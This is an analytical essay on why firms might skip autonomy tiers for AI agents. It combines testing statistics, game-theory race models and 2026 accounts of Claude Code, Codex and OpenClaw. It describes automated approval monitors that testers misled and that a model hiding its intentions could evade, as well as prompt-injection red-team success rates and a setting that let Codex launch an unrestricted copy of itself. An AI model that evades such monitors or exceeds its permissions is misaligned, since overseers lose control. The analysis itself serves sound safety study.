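No realistic test of this kind can rule out rare, severe failures. Suppose an agent with access to the retailer's database deletes all the customer records once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 3,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of revealing this. Ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 tasks without a deletion, or more than 16 years at 50 tasks a day. But if the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day after its promotion, it will delete the records about once every 100 days.

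*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The retailer should instead make the failure impossible or recoverable, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete records, keeping backups or requiring approval for deletions. The same applies to fraud, because someone trying to cheat the agent will look for requests it handles badly, which makes its failure rate with ordinary customers a poor guide to how it will handle fraudsters.

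### When a new model arrives first

The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines many tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. A firm that reviews 50 tasks a day can review 2,450 in seven weeks, too few for the 0.1% test. If its reviewers work only on weekdays, they review 1,750 in that time, and the full test takes 12 weeks.

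The table shows how much of a model's time in use remains after testing, assuming the firm restarts the count with each new model and no failures slow the agent down.

| Time the firm keeps each model | Share left after the 1% test (6 days) | Share left after the 0.1% test (60 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 84% |
| 3 months | 93% | 33% |
| 7 weeks | 88% | None |

Most firms replace their models less often than every seven weeks. A firm does not have to switch whenever another model takes the lead, and the new leader often comes from a different vendor. A higher-scoring model may also be no better at handling routine refunds. The pressure to switch is greatest in work such as programming, where a more capable model can complete tasks that the old one couldn't.

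A firm that abandons the 0.1% test whenever a new model takes the lead will rarely promote an agent. It would do better to finish the test and then begin testing whichever model leads by then. In the meantime, it can keep using the last model that passed.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Giving a new model some credit for its predecessor's record can be too optimistic even when the new model is certain to be more reliable, as *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows for software-based systems.

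Suppose the old agent was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of tasks, while the new agent is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 0.3%. The new agent then completes 299 tasks without a failure. If the firm reuses its beliefs about the old agent, it will estimate the chance of failure on the next task at 0.05%. The correct figure is 0.09%. The new agent's possible fault would cause fewer failures and so be harder to detect, which makes the clean run weaker evidence that the fault is absent.

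Old evidence is more useful after a small change. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when a firm may reuse an earlier test result. One condition is that the test's declared dependencies haven't changed. They applied the idea to 38,083 saved changes in 714 public machine-learning projects. Reusing results avoided 83.4% of the reruns, but 3.3% of the changes led to reuse of an outdated result because the project hadn't declared everything the result depended on. Automatically adding the code that each step imports to the declared dependencies cut that share to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the reruns.

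These were public projects, and the method misses some dependencies, so firms may see different rates. The approach helps little when a firm replaces the model, since almost everything an agent does depends on the model. It helps more when the firm changes a tool that the agent never uses for refunds.

An agent that learns on the job can change while reviewers are still testing it. In *The Digital Apprentice*, corrections start to influence later outputs within hours. Shajari argues that an agent should not automatically keep its authority after such learning. A firm could freeze the agent's memory for the final test, but it would then have to decide how much the agent may learn afterwards before being tested again.

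Replaying old tasks can save much of the time. If the retailer has kept 3,000 past refunds with known correct answers, a new model can probably work through them overnight. AWS runs these kinds of tests whenever a developer changes an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, and blocks the release after a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case. A replay can also include far more rare tasks. If the retailer handles 50 refunds a day and 2% are disputes, it needs 299 days to collect 299 disputes, but it may already have that many on file.

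Replay is best for rejecting bad models early and reducing the number of live tasks that people must review. It can't show how a customer would have answered a question that the old agent never asked. A collection of difficult cases also can't show how often the agent will fail in normal use, unless the firm corrects for how common each case is.

Staged release can remove much of the remaining delay. The retailer could let a new model pay refunds of up to $50 without waiting for approval and have employees check them afterwards. Even if the model failed on 1% of 3,000 refunds, the mistakes would cost at most $1,500. But larger refunds may attract more fraud, so the retailer would need new evidence each time it raised the limit. Staged release works less well for actions such as closing an account, which have no small version to start with.

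### Why faster progress raises the cost

Waiting for approval takes about the same time no matter how often developers release new models. In the earlier example, approving four irreversible actions adds about 13 minutes to a task whether the model is a week or a year old. Those minutes may become more valuable as agents get more done.

If a firm spends D days testing each model for promotion and keeps the model for L days in total, the model spends D/L of that time below the higher tier. If the firm keeps each model half as long, that share doubles, even though the firm tests no more carefully. A rival that grants full autonomy on the first day loses none of that time.

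The firm can avoid this loss by using its old model until the new one passes, but then its model is always older than its rival's. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for other models. A 60-day delay therefore leaves the firm about 2.3 points behind at the faster rate or about one point at the slower, and how much that gap matters depends on the work.

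A firm with enough tasks can shorten the delay by paying more reviewers. At five minutes each, 2,995 reviews take about 250 hours and cost about $7,500, or about $56,000 a year if the firm repeats the test every seven weeks. A retailer with 5,000 refunds a day could afford that and finish each test within a day. A shop with ten refunds a day would need 300 days however many reviewers it hired, so it has much more to gain from skipping the test.

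## When a firm gains by skipping tiers: a simple model

Suppose two retailers compete for the same customers, and both use agents to pay refunds, cancel orders and close accounts. Each earns 50 a year in profit while both keep their agents on tiers. If only one skips the tiers and grants full autonomy, its faster service takes g = 10 of profit from the other. Full autonomy also causes more mistakes, such as wrongful account closures, so each firm that skips causes extra harm with an expected cost of H = 30 a year. The firm pays a share s of that cost, and customers and bystanders bear the rest.

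The table shows both firms' profits, with A's first, for s = 0.2. At that value, a firm that skips pays for 6 of the 30. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | B keeps its tiers | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its tiers | 50, 50 | 40, 54 |
| A skips | 54, 40 | 44, 44 |

If B keeps its tiers, A earns 54 by skipping and 50 by keeping its own. If B skips, A earns 44 by skipping and 40 by keeping its tiers. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 44, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept their tiers. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

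Skipping tiers changes a firm's profit by g − sH, whatever its rival does. It raises profit when s is below g/H, or one third. A firm that bears more than a third of the harm therefore keeps its tiers even if its rival skips them.

The two firms together lose 12 when both skip, while everyone else loses 48. If s were zero, the firms would lose nothing and everyone else would lose 60. A low s therefore makes skipping more tempting and gives the firms less reason to agree to stop.

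Few firms choose between full checking and none. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the choice as one of degree. Each firm decides how much to spend on verifying its agents' work, and weighs that cost against the part of the harm it will have to pay for. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a share x of actions costs 15x² and leaves expected harm of 30(1 − x). The firm minimises

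15x² + 30s(1 − x),

which gives x = s. At s = 0.2 it checks a fifth of its agents' actions, although checking all of them would give the lowest total cost.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying unverified agents can be in a firm's own interest, and that its spending on verification collapses as its share of the harm approaches zero. They add that one firm's spending produces tools and precedents that its rivals can use, which gives each firm a further reason to spend too little. They only sketch this part of their theory and leave the full proofs to a later version.

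### When autonomy creates real value

The 10 that a firm takes from its rival is no gain to society, because the rival loses the same amount. But autonomy can also create value, v, for instance by saving reviewers' time. If the firm keeps that value, it profits from skipping when g + v is greater than sH, so the threshold for s becomes (g + v)/H. Society gains from skipping only when v is greater than H.

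| Value created, v | The firm skips if s is below | Effect on society of one firm skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | Loses 30 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Loses 25 |
| 20 | 1 | Loses 10 |
| 25 | It skips even at s = 1 | Loses 5 |
| 40 | It skips even at s = 1 | Gains 10 |

When v is between 20 and 30, a firm will skip even if it pays for all the harm, because it is still rewarded for taking its rival's customers. Society will be worse off. At v = 25, a firm that skips alone gains 35 and pays 30 for the harm. If both skip, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 45 instead of 50.

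Skipping a tier can also be efficient. The extra refund reviews would have cost the retailer more than the mistakes they prevented. The retailer would have paid for those mistakes itself, so it made the right decision by acting in its own interest.

Firms can also be too cautious. Suppose autonomy creates value of 40, but customers receive 30 of it as faster service at the same price. A firm that bears all the harm would gain 10 from its rival and 10 in savings but pay 30 for the harm, so it would keep its tiers. Society would have gained 10 if the firm had skipped them, because the value of 40 exceeds the harm of 30.

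### The case that competition rewards care

The model so far assumes that customers respond to speed and ignore risk. But the standard view in the economics of product safety is that markets give firms reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy another. A firm that causes harm also damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. A firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore count much of the harm as its own cost.

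This argument is strong in the two-firm game. Suppose that of the 30 in expected harm, the firm pays 6, its customers bear 18 and bystanders bear 6. If customers knew their share and paid correspondingly less, the firm would in effect bear 24, or 80% of the harm, and skipping would be a clear mistake. Even if customers took account of only 23% of the harm they bear, the firm's cost would rise above 10 and it would keep its tiers.

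The reward for speed may also be smaller than it looks. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. A retailer that waited a year could copy what worked and avoid the account closures that made the news. The game also leaves out that many people who run and work for these firms care about harm for its own sake.

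Careful firms might have a further advantage with AI agents. Catalini and colleagues argue that once every firm can buy cheap, capable agents, having one no longer distinguishes a firm from its rivals. Firms then compete on whether they can guarantee the agent's work and compensate the customer if it goes wrong. On this view, the months an agent spends at a low tier are valuable because they give the firm the record of failures it needs to know what a guarantee will cost.

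A guarantee could also solve the problem of customers who cannot judge safety for themselves. If a firm promises to cover the 18 that its customers would otherwise bear, it raises its s to 0.8. A firm that keeps its tiers can make this promise cheaply because it doesn't cause the extra harm, while a firm that skips tiers would lose money on it. Customers could learn something about a firm's tiers from what it is willing to guarantee.

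The main weakness in the case is a lack of information. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't easily assess a complex AI system and that developers may misjudge it too. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but by then the failures would have hurt people. Some failures are also too rare for waiting to work. Even a firm's own tests would probably miss them, and a customer who requests two refunds a year will learn almost nothing from her own experience.

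If buyers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they won't pay more for care, and careless firms can use their lower costs to undercut careful ones. Catalini and colleagues expect this outcome where liability is weak, and expect firms to compete on guarantees only once failures are costly to them. Their optimistic argument therefore depends on s already being high. A guarantee to customers also doesn't protect bystanders, and it is worth only as much as the firm can pay.

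Drug companies also compete to reach the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies bear more of the losses when their products fail. Companies can therefore compete and still be careful, though this example doesn't show that competition alone makes them so.

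Reliability probably gives a firm a competitive advantage where failures are frequent, easy to notice and harmful to the buyer. A retailer whose agent regularly refuses valid refunds will lose customers. Competition offers much less protection against the rare deletion of customer records, or against leaks of data belonging to people who never chose the retailer.

### Repeated play and hidden tiers

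Rival firms usually compete for years, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each retailer keeps its tiers until the other skips, and then skips for good. At s = 0.2, a firm that breaks this pattern gains 4 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. Let δ be the value today of a unit of profit next year. Keeping tiers is worthwhile if

4 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4.

Most firms value next year's profit at far more than 40% of this year's, so restraint looks easy to sustain in this example. The general condition is δ ≥ 1 − sH/g, which is harder to meet when firms bear less of the harm. At s = 0.05, δ must be at least 0.85. If firms bear none of the harm (s = 0), no firm is patient enough for repeated play to help, because firms lose nothing when they all skip tiers, and so the threat of mutual skipping doesn't deter them.

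Firms also need to see each other's tiers. If a firm can skip for L years before its rival finds out, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − sH/g. With δ = 0.9 and s = 0.2, restraint could in theory survive an eight-year delay, although a firm losing a fifth of its profit would probably look for the reason sooner. At s = 0.05, the rival must find out within about a year, which could be difficult because a firm can widen its agent's authority without changing the tier's label.

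Askell and colleagues agree that cooperation is easier in repeated games, but they list similar obstacles. Firms may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, and very rapid progress could make the repeated game more like a one-shot game.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would choose to stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

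If the news travels too slowly, a firm that stops alone may wait a long time for its rival to follow. In some equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing its own plan), both firms then race until disaster strikes. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the disaster ruins the firms themselves. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, both firms can skip tiers even if they observe each other perfectly.

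Software could make tiers easier to observe. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a result by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma because each can read the other's program and choose accordingly. Two retailers could in principle adopt permission systems that keep the tiers only while the other's code does the same. Each would have to inspect the code its rival is actually running, which few firms would allow.

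### Close races and crowded markets

A firm with a large lead has less reason to skip. If one retailer's product is so much better that only 4 in profit could shift between the firms, g falls to 4. At s = 0.2, skipping costs 6, which is more than g, so neither firm skips.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proves a related result for a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures how much it minds losing.

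If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing mattered less (e = 0.3), a leader with the same lead would choose complete safety. This protection ends when the lead does, and leads among language models have recently been short.

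*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that disaster in this model affects all the firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, assumes that only the unsafe player bears the risk. Neither assumption fits a retailer whose customers bear the harm from most of its mistakes. But the race between teams shows that a large personal stake may not be enough to make a competitor careful. At e = 1, losing is as bad as disaster, so avoiding disaster does not help a team that is about to lose. A start-up that will close unless it wins customers this year is in a similar position.

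The same race suggests that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, which seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's findings. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

The two results concern different facts about a rival. A team that knows a rival's capability can tell how close the race is and how much risk it must take to win, whereas knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop as well. This is a reason for firms to publish what authority their AI agents hold, but it doesn't imply that they should also publish how close they are to winning a contract.

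Adding competitors often makes a race riskier. In the no-information case, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. In the retailers' game, the number of firms matters most when one firm's mistakes also hurt its rivals, perhaps because customers stop trusting all such agents. Suppose the industry bears 24 of the 30 in harm, split equally among its firms, and skipping is still worth 10 in business to each. With two firms, each would bear 12 of the harm it caused by skipping, so it keeps its tiers. With three, each would bear only 8, so all three skip. Each then earns 26 instead of 50, because it also bears part of the harm its rivals cause.

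Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, prove a similar result for job losses. In their model, N identical firms decide what share of their work to automate. A firm saves an amount a for each automated task, but the worker it dismisses spends ℓ less on the industry's products. The firm keeps the whole saving and bears only 1/N of the lost sales. If k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, then, between the limits of no automation and full automation,

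- each firm automates a share (a − ℓ/N)/k of its work; and
- the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is (a − ℓ)/k.

With their illustrative values, a is 70% of the wage and ℓ is 35%. Two firms would automate 1.5 times as much as is best for them jointly, and a very large number of firms would automate about twice as much. Every firm knows this but still automates at that rate because it is the firm's best choice whatever the others do. An agreement among some of the firms reduces the excess automation, but only an agreement among all of them eliminates it. A tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose because of it, would also eliminate the excess.

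The result depends on dismissed workers losing income, and the firms would automate too little if those workers soon found better-paid jobs. The harm also stays within the market, so a monopolist would restrain itself because all the lost sales would be its own. It would have less reason for restraint if the harm fell on outsiders. A retailer with no competitors cannot take business from rivals by skipping tiers, but at s = 0.2 it would still skip for any saving above 6, even though the expected harm is 30.

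### One reckless entrant

Firms in the same market can bear different shares of the harm. Suppose the expected harm of 30 comes from a 1% annual chance of a loss of 3,000, and the law makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes. An established retailer with assets of 1,500 can pay half of that loss, so its s is 0.5. A new firm with assets of 300 can pay only a tenth before it goes bankrupt, so its s is 0.1.

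The entrant skips tiers, takes 10 of profit from the established firm and expects to pay only 3 for the harm. The established firm's profit falls to 40, but it would fall to 35 if the firm also skipped. The firm therefore keeps its tiers, though its managers might feel strong pressure to skip them as they lose customers to the entrant.

A price war can change this. Suppose the firm that skips tiers wins customers partly by cutting prices, so it gains only 10 while the other firm loses 18. For an established firm with s = 0.5, the profits are now as follows.

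| | Rival keeps its tiers | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its tiers | 50 | 32 |
| The firm skips | 45 | 35 |

The firm now does best by matching its rival. Two established firms could keep their tiers for years without any agreement, then abandon them after one reckless firm entered the market.

Trust matters in this situation. If p is the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will keep its tiers, it should keep its own when

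50p + 32(1 − p) > 45p + 35(1 − p),

which means when p is above 37.5%. Askell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to identify what helps firms cooperate, including confidence in each other, a small loss from being the only careful firm and a small gain from being the only careless one. In the original game at s = 0.2, skipping was worth 4 more whatever the rival did, so no amount of trust would have helped.

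Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which each firm fears that its rival might be a type that never stops. In a version where firms want to stop if their rivals do, too little trust makes every equilibrium end in disaster. With moderate trust, firms may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate trust, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

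It is hard to tell which game firms are in from what they say. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors joined it. These statements fit both a game in which trust would be enough to sustain a slowdown and a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would also prefer mutual restraint but would break the agreement if nobody could enforce it.

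*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is against a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. This matters for firms that match their rivals, since one that skips tiers may lead its rivals to skip them too. It matters much less for a firm whose s is so low that it gains from skipping even if its rival follows.

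*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about the same race. It finds that even an enormous catastrophe may not deter firms from deploying early if it would hit all of them. For example, if a rival is certain to cause the disaster anyway, a firm that holds back loses the race and still suffers the disaster. Most mistakes by today's business agents are different, because a firm that keeps its tiers prevents the harm its own agents would have caused.

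### What could keep firms on their tiers

The most direct remedy is to raise s, through liability law or a guarantee that customers demand. In the original game, raising it from 0.2 to just over one third is enough. A higher s also makes repeated cooperation easier and, unlike a ban, lets a firm skip tiers when autonomy creates more value than harm. But the law can't make a firm pay more than it has, so the entrant with assets of 300 would still skip.

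A firm also has to know the cost before it decides. Suppose s is 0.5 and the managers estimate the expected harm at 15 when it is really 30. They expect to pay 7.5 to gain 10, so they skip and later find that the true cost was 15. A risk-rated insurance premium, which rises with the measured risk of the firm's own agents, could put that cost into this year's budget. If the entrant had to insure the whole loss, its small assets would no longer protect it from the cost.

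The remaining option is to reduce g. If large buyers, or the standards they rely on, exclude firms that skip tiers, those firms win less business by skipping. At s = 0.2, closing just over 40% of the contested market to firms that skip would bring g below 6, and both retailers would keep their tiers. This works even against a firm with no assets, and nobody has to prove afterwards which agent caused the harm. However, it can also block efficient skipping.

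Reducing g also prevents socially harmful skipping that a higher s can't. Even a firm that pays for all the harm (s = 1) gains g + v − H by skipping, so it will skip in some cases where society loses. If skipping also takes no business from rivals (g = 0), the gain is v − H, the same as society's, and a firm that keeps all the value it creates will skip only when society gains.

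## How vendors and deployers have behaved under competition

In the model, a firm's choice depends mainly on the business it would gain by skipping tiers and on its share of the harm. Firms rarely publish either figure, but vendors announce their agents' default settings and sometimes release data on how customers use the agents. In 2026, several companies also had to decide in public how to respond after an agent caused damage.

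### Users widened their agents' authority themselves

People give Claude Code more authority as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which runs every action without a prompt, in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval before each action by default, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

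Some of the rise may be due to the kind of people who became experienced users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had started about five a day. People who rely on an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had run around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interrupting is a weaker safeguard than approval for irreversible actions. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a user who sees a deletion in the output is too late to stop it.

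By June 2026, many users had come close to turning off prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, in which case nearly half had such a broad rule, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter did. The share of users who had written a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

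In total, 62% of users had used bypass mode or had told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. The habit of skipping approval prompts therefore extended beyond the quarter of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode.

Developers would skip tiers even in a firm with no competitors. A developer who turns off prompts saves time at once, whereas a deleted database harms his employer and its customers far more than it harms him. In the model's terms, he receives much of the value v and bears little of the harm. Competition may add to this incentive, since a manager who wants twice as many pull requests gives developers another reason to stop reading prompts. Anthropic's data can't separate the two causes.

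### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from the February study, arguing that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

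The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, and the median turn length barely changed throughout. The evidence is therefore about a small group of ambitious users.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, because METR measured how long a human would need and gave the model tasks without real consequences. A refund agent that failed half the time would also never leave the lowest tier. An overhang is a good reason to collect evidence sooner, but a firm that widened an agent's authority on that basis alone would be skipping a tier.

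### OpenClaw and the rush to release agents

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by Peter Steinberger, is the closest real case to the reckless entrant in the model. It can read a user's messages, send emails and make bookings. Goldman (2026) reported in February, in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that it had attracted a devoted following within weeks. Two security experts told her that its appeal was its lack of restrictions. OpenClaw decides for itself when to use its add-on "skills" and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can become a serious one.

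A free project has no revenue to lose and little money to pay for damage, so it bears almost none of the harm itself. The project's early users were mostly hobbyists, who bore much of the risk on their own computers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman it was good that hobbyists were trying such a system before companies. The experts expected companies to adopt it much more slowly but to feel pressure to deploy something similar eventually.

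Vendors came under pressure within weeks. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, published in March, excitement about OpenClaw led Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others to fast-track their own agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reports that OpenAI hired Steinberger to lead its work on personal agents.

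The evidence that OpenClaw influenced these companies is much stronger for some than for others. Nvidia's NemoClaw is a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity presented its agent as a safer alternative to OpenClaw, so both were plainly responding to it. OpenAI's choice of Steinberger is also hard to explain otherwise. The link to Anthropic is Axios's interpretation. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, in January, and in March it added Dispatch, which lets the user start Cowork tasks from a phone. It might well have added Dispatch without OpenClaw's influence. Axios also reports that the attention Cowork received drew more people to OpenClaw, so the influence ran in both directions.

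These companies responded to OpenClaw's popularity with agents that could do similar things, but they advertised tighter security instead of fewer restrictions. This supports Askell and colleagues' view that buyers can reward care, at least when the buyers are businesses and the dangers of the careless product are in the news. It is weaker evidence about tiers, because an agent that is safer than OpenClaw could still have much more authority than its vendor would have allowed a year earlier. A quick release skips a tier only if the vendor lacked the evidence its own scheme required, and most vendors haven't published such a scheme.

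The business at stake was also small relative to the excitement. According to Tech Brew, Perplexity's browser agent peaked at 2.8 million weekly users and ChatGPT's fell below one million, while ChatGPT as a whole had 900 million. Walmart pulled back from an experiment that let people buy its goods inside ChatGPT, because shoppers there completed purchases at about a third of the rate on Walmart's own site. A retailer that had skipped autonomy tiers to keep up would have taken the risk for very little extra business.

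### Claude Code and Codex replace the human approver

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, competes directly with Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked about each action, but Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area whose limits the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the user's project without asking, but needs a person's approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI recommends read-only access for folders without version history, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

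Both companies introduced an automated approval check in the spring of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes an option on the Team plan, as a preview | |
| Late April | | Auto-review becomes an option |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available | |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces that auto mode will be the default | A new command-line option turns on Auto-review without a change to the settings file |
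| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | |
| Late October | Planned extension of the default to most other Claude apps on those plans | |
| By 24 November | Auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan | |

Neither company gave the other's settings as a reason for its changes, though the order of events looks like a race, with Anthropic moving first, OpenAI following a month later and Anthropic then going further. In March, Anthropic offered auto mode as a safer alternative to bypass mode, which some developers were using to avoid constant prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gave much the same explanation for OpenAI. Frustrated users were switching to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts, or were writing overly broad rules. One OpenAI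 employee's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with every restriction turned off.

The dates also reveal little about whether either company was responding to the other. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, describes the new Codex option on the same day that Anthropic announced its default, so the option is very unlikely to have been a reaction to the announcement. Two companies whose customers have the same complaint may reach the same solution independently, or they may watch each other closely without saying so. Codex let users edit project files without prompts before Anthropic did so by default. This could have made Claude Code's prompts seem worse by comparison, but no public statement confirms that it affected Anthropic's decision.

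OpenAI's Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

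In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it, and that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. They call Auto-review a compromise that is somewhat slower than full access and somewhat less certain than traditional security rules.

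The largest change was Anthropic's decision to make the automated check the default. In March, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments, but less than five months later auto mode became the normal way to run Claude Code on ordinary computers. Anthropic had collected evidence in between, including its experiment with paid testers and attacks by outside specialists. The change was therefore closer to a promotion than to a skipped tier, though Anthropic set and judged the test itself. It had already argued in the February study against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

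Anthropic kept Enterprise customers on the old default at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. By 24 November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for them too, so the delay lasted less than 15 weeks. Anthropic's announcement did not make the later switch depend on how auto mode performed for the first group of customers.

Two other changes made it easier to give up manual approval. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the check requires. It also added an option to the approval prompt for shell commands that accepts the command and switches the session to auto mode. A user who is tired of prompts therefore sees this option when he is most likely to take it. Switching improves safety if he would otherwise have turned on bypass mode, but reduces it if he would have kept reading the prompts.

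Auto mode is a lower autonomy tier for users with very broad permission rules. It ignores rules that allow any shell command or any Python program, so it checks commands that used to run unchecked. The same default reduces these users' exposure but gives the agent more authority with users who had carefully reviewed each command.

OpenAI has made Codex's permissions stricter in some ways and looser in others. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that the August versions removed an option called "full-auto". Despite its name, this option had become an outdated way to select the ordinary sandbox, so removing it took away little authority. The sandbox now also blocks any access request that it can't evaluate. But OpenAI also retired a stricter setting that made Codex ask before running any command not known to be safe.

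The vendors also compete on safety. For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack both products with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

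The result is also weak evidence about which approval check is better. With the checks turned off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the models. Still, a vendor that pays for such a comparison expects some customers to choose the safer product, whereas the simple game assumes that customers notice only speed.

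### The personal agents of autumn 2026

In the autumn, competition spread from coding to agents that run people's errands. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and SpaceX's Grok Bot as recent entrants alongside Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. Its author, von Thun, who campaigns for stronger competition policy, argues that an agent that knows a person's preferences and connects to their bank, calendar and email will be much harder to leave than a chatbot. If he is right, a firm that wins a customer now may keep them for years, which would make g much larger than one year's profit and give every vendor a stronger reason to hurry.

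HotNews.ro, a Romanian news site, described in October what several of these agents do. Muse can send emails, book accommodation and buy tickets. It works in the background in its own virtual environment and asks the user for approval when needed. Gemini Spark reads a user's email and documents and can reorganise their schedule. OpenAI's dots carry a project from start to finish while the user does something else, and the user checks the result afterwards. Duet regularly checks work applications and prepares summaries and reports.

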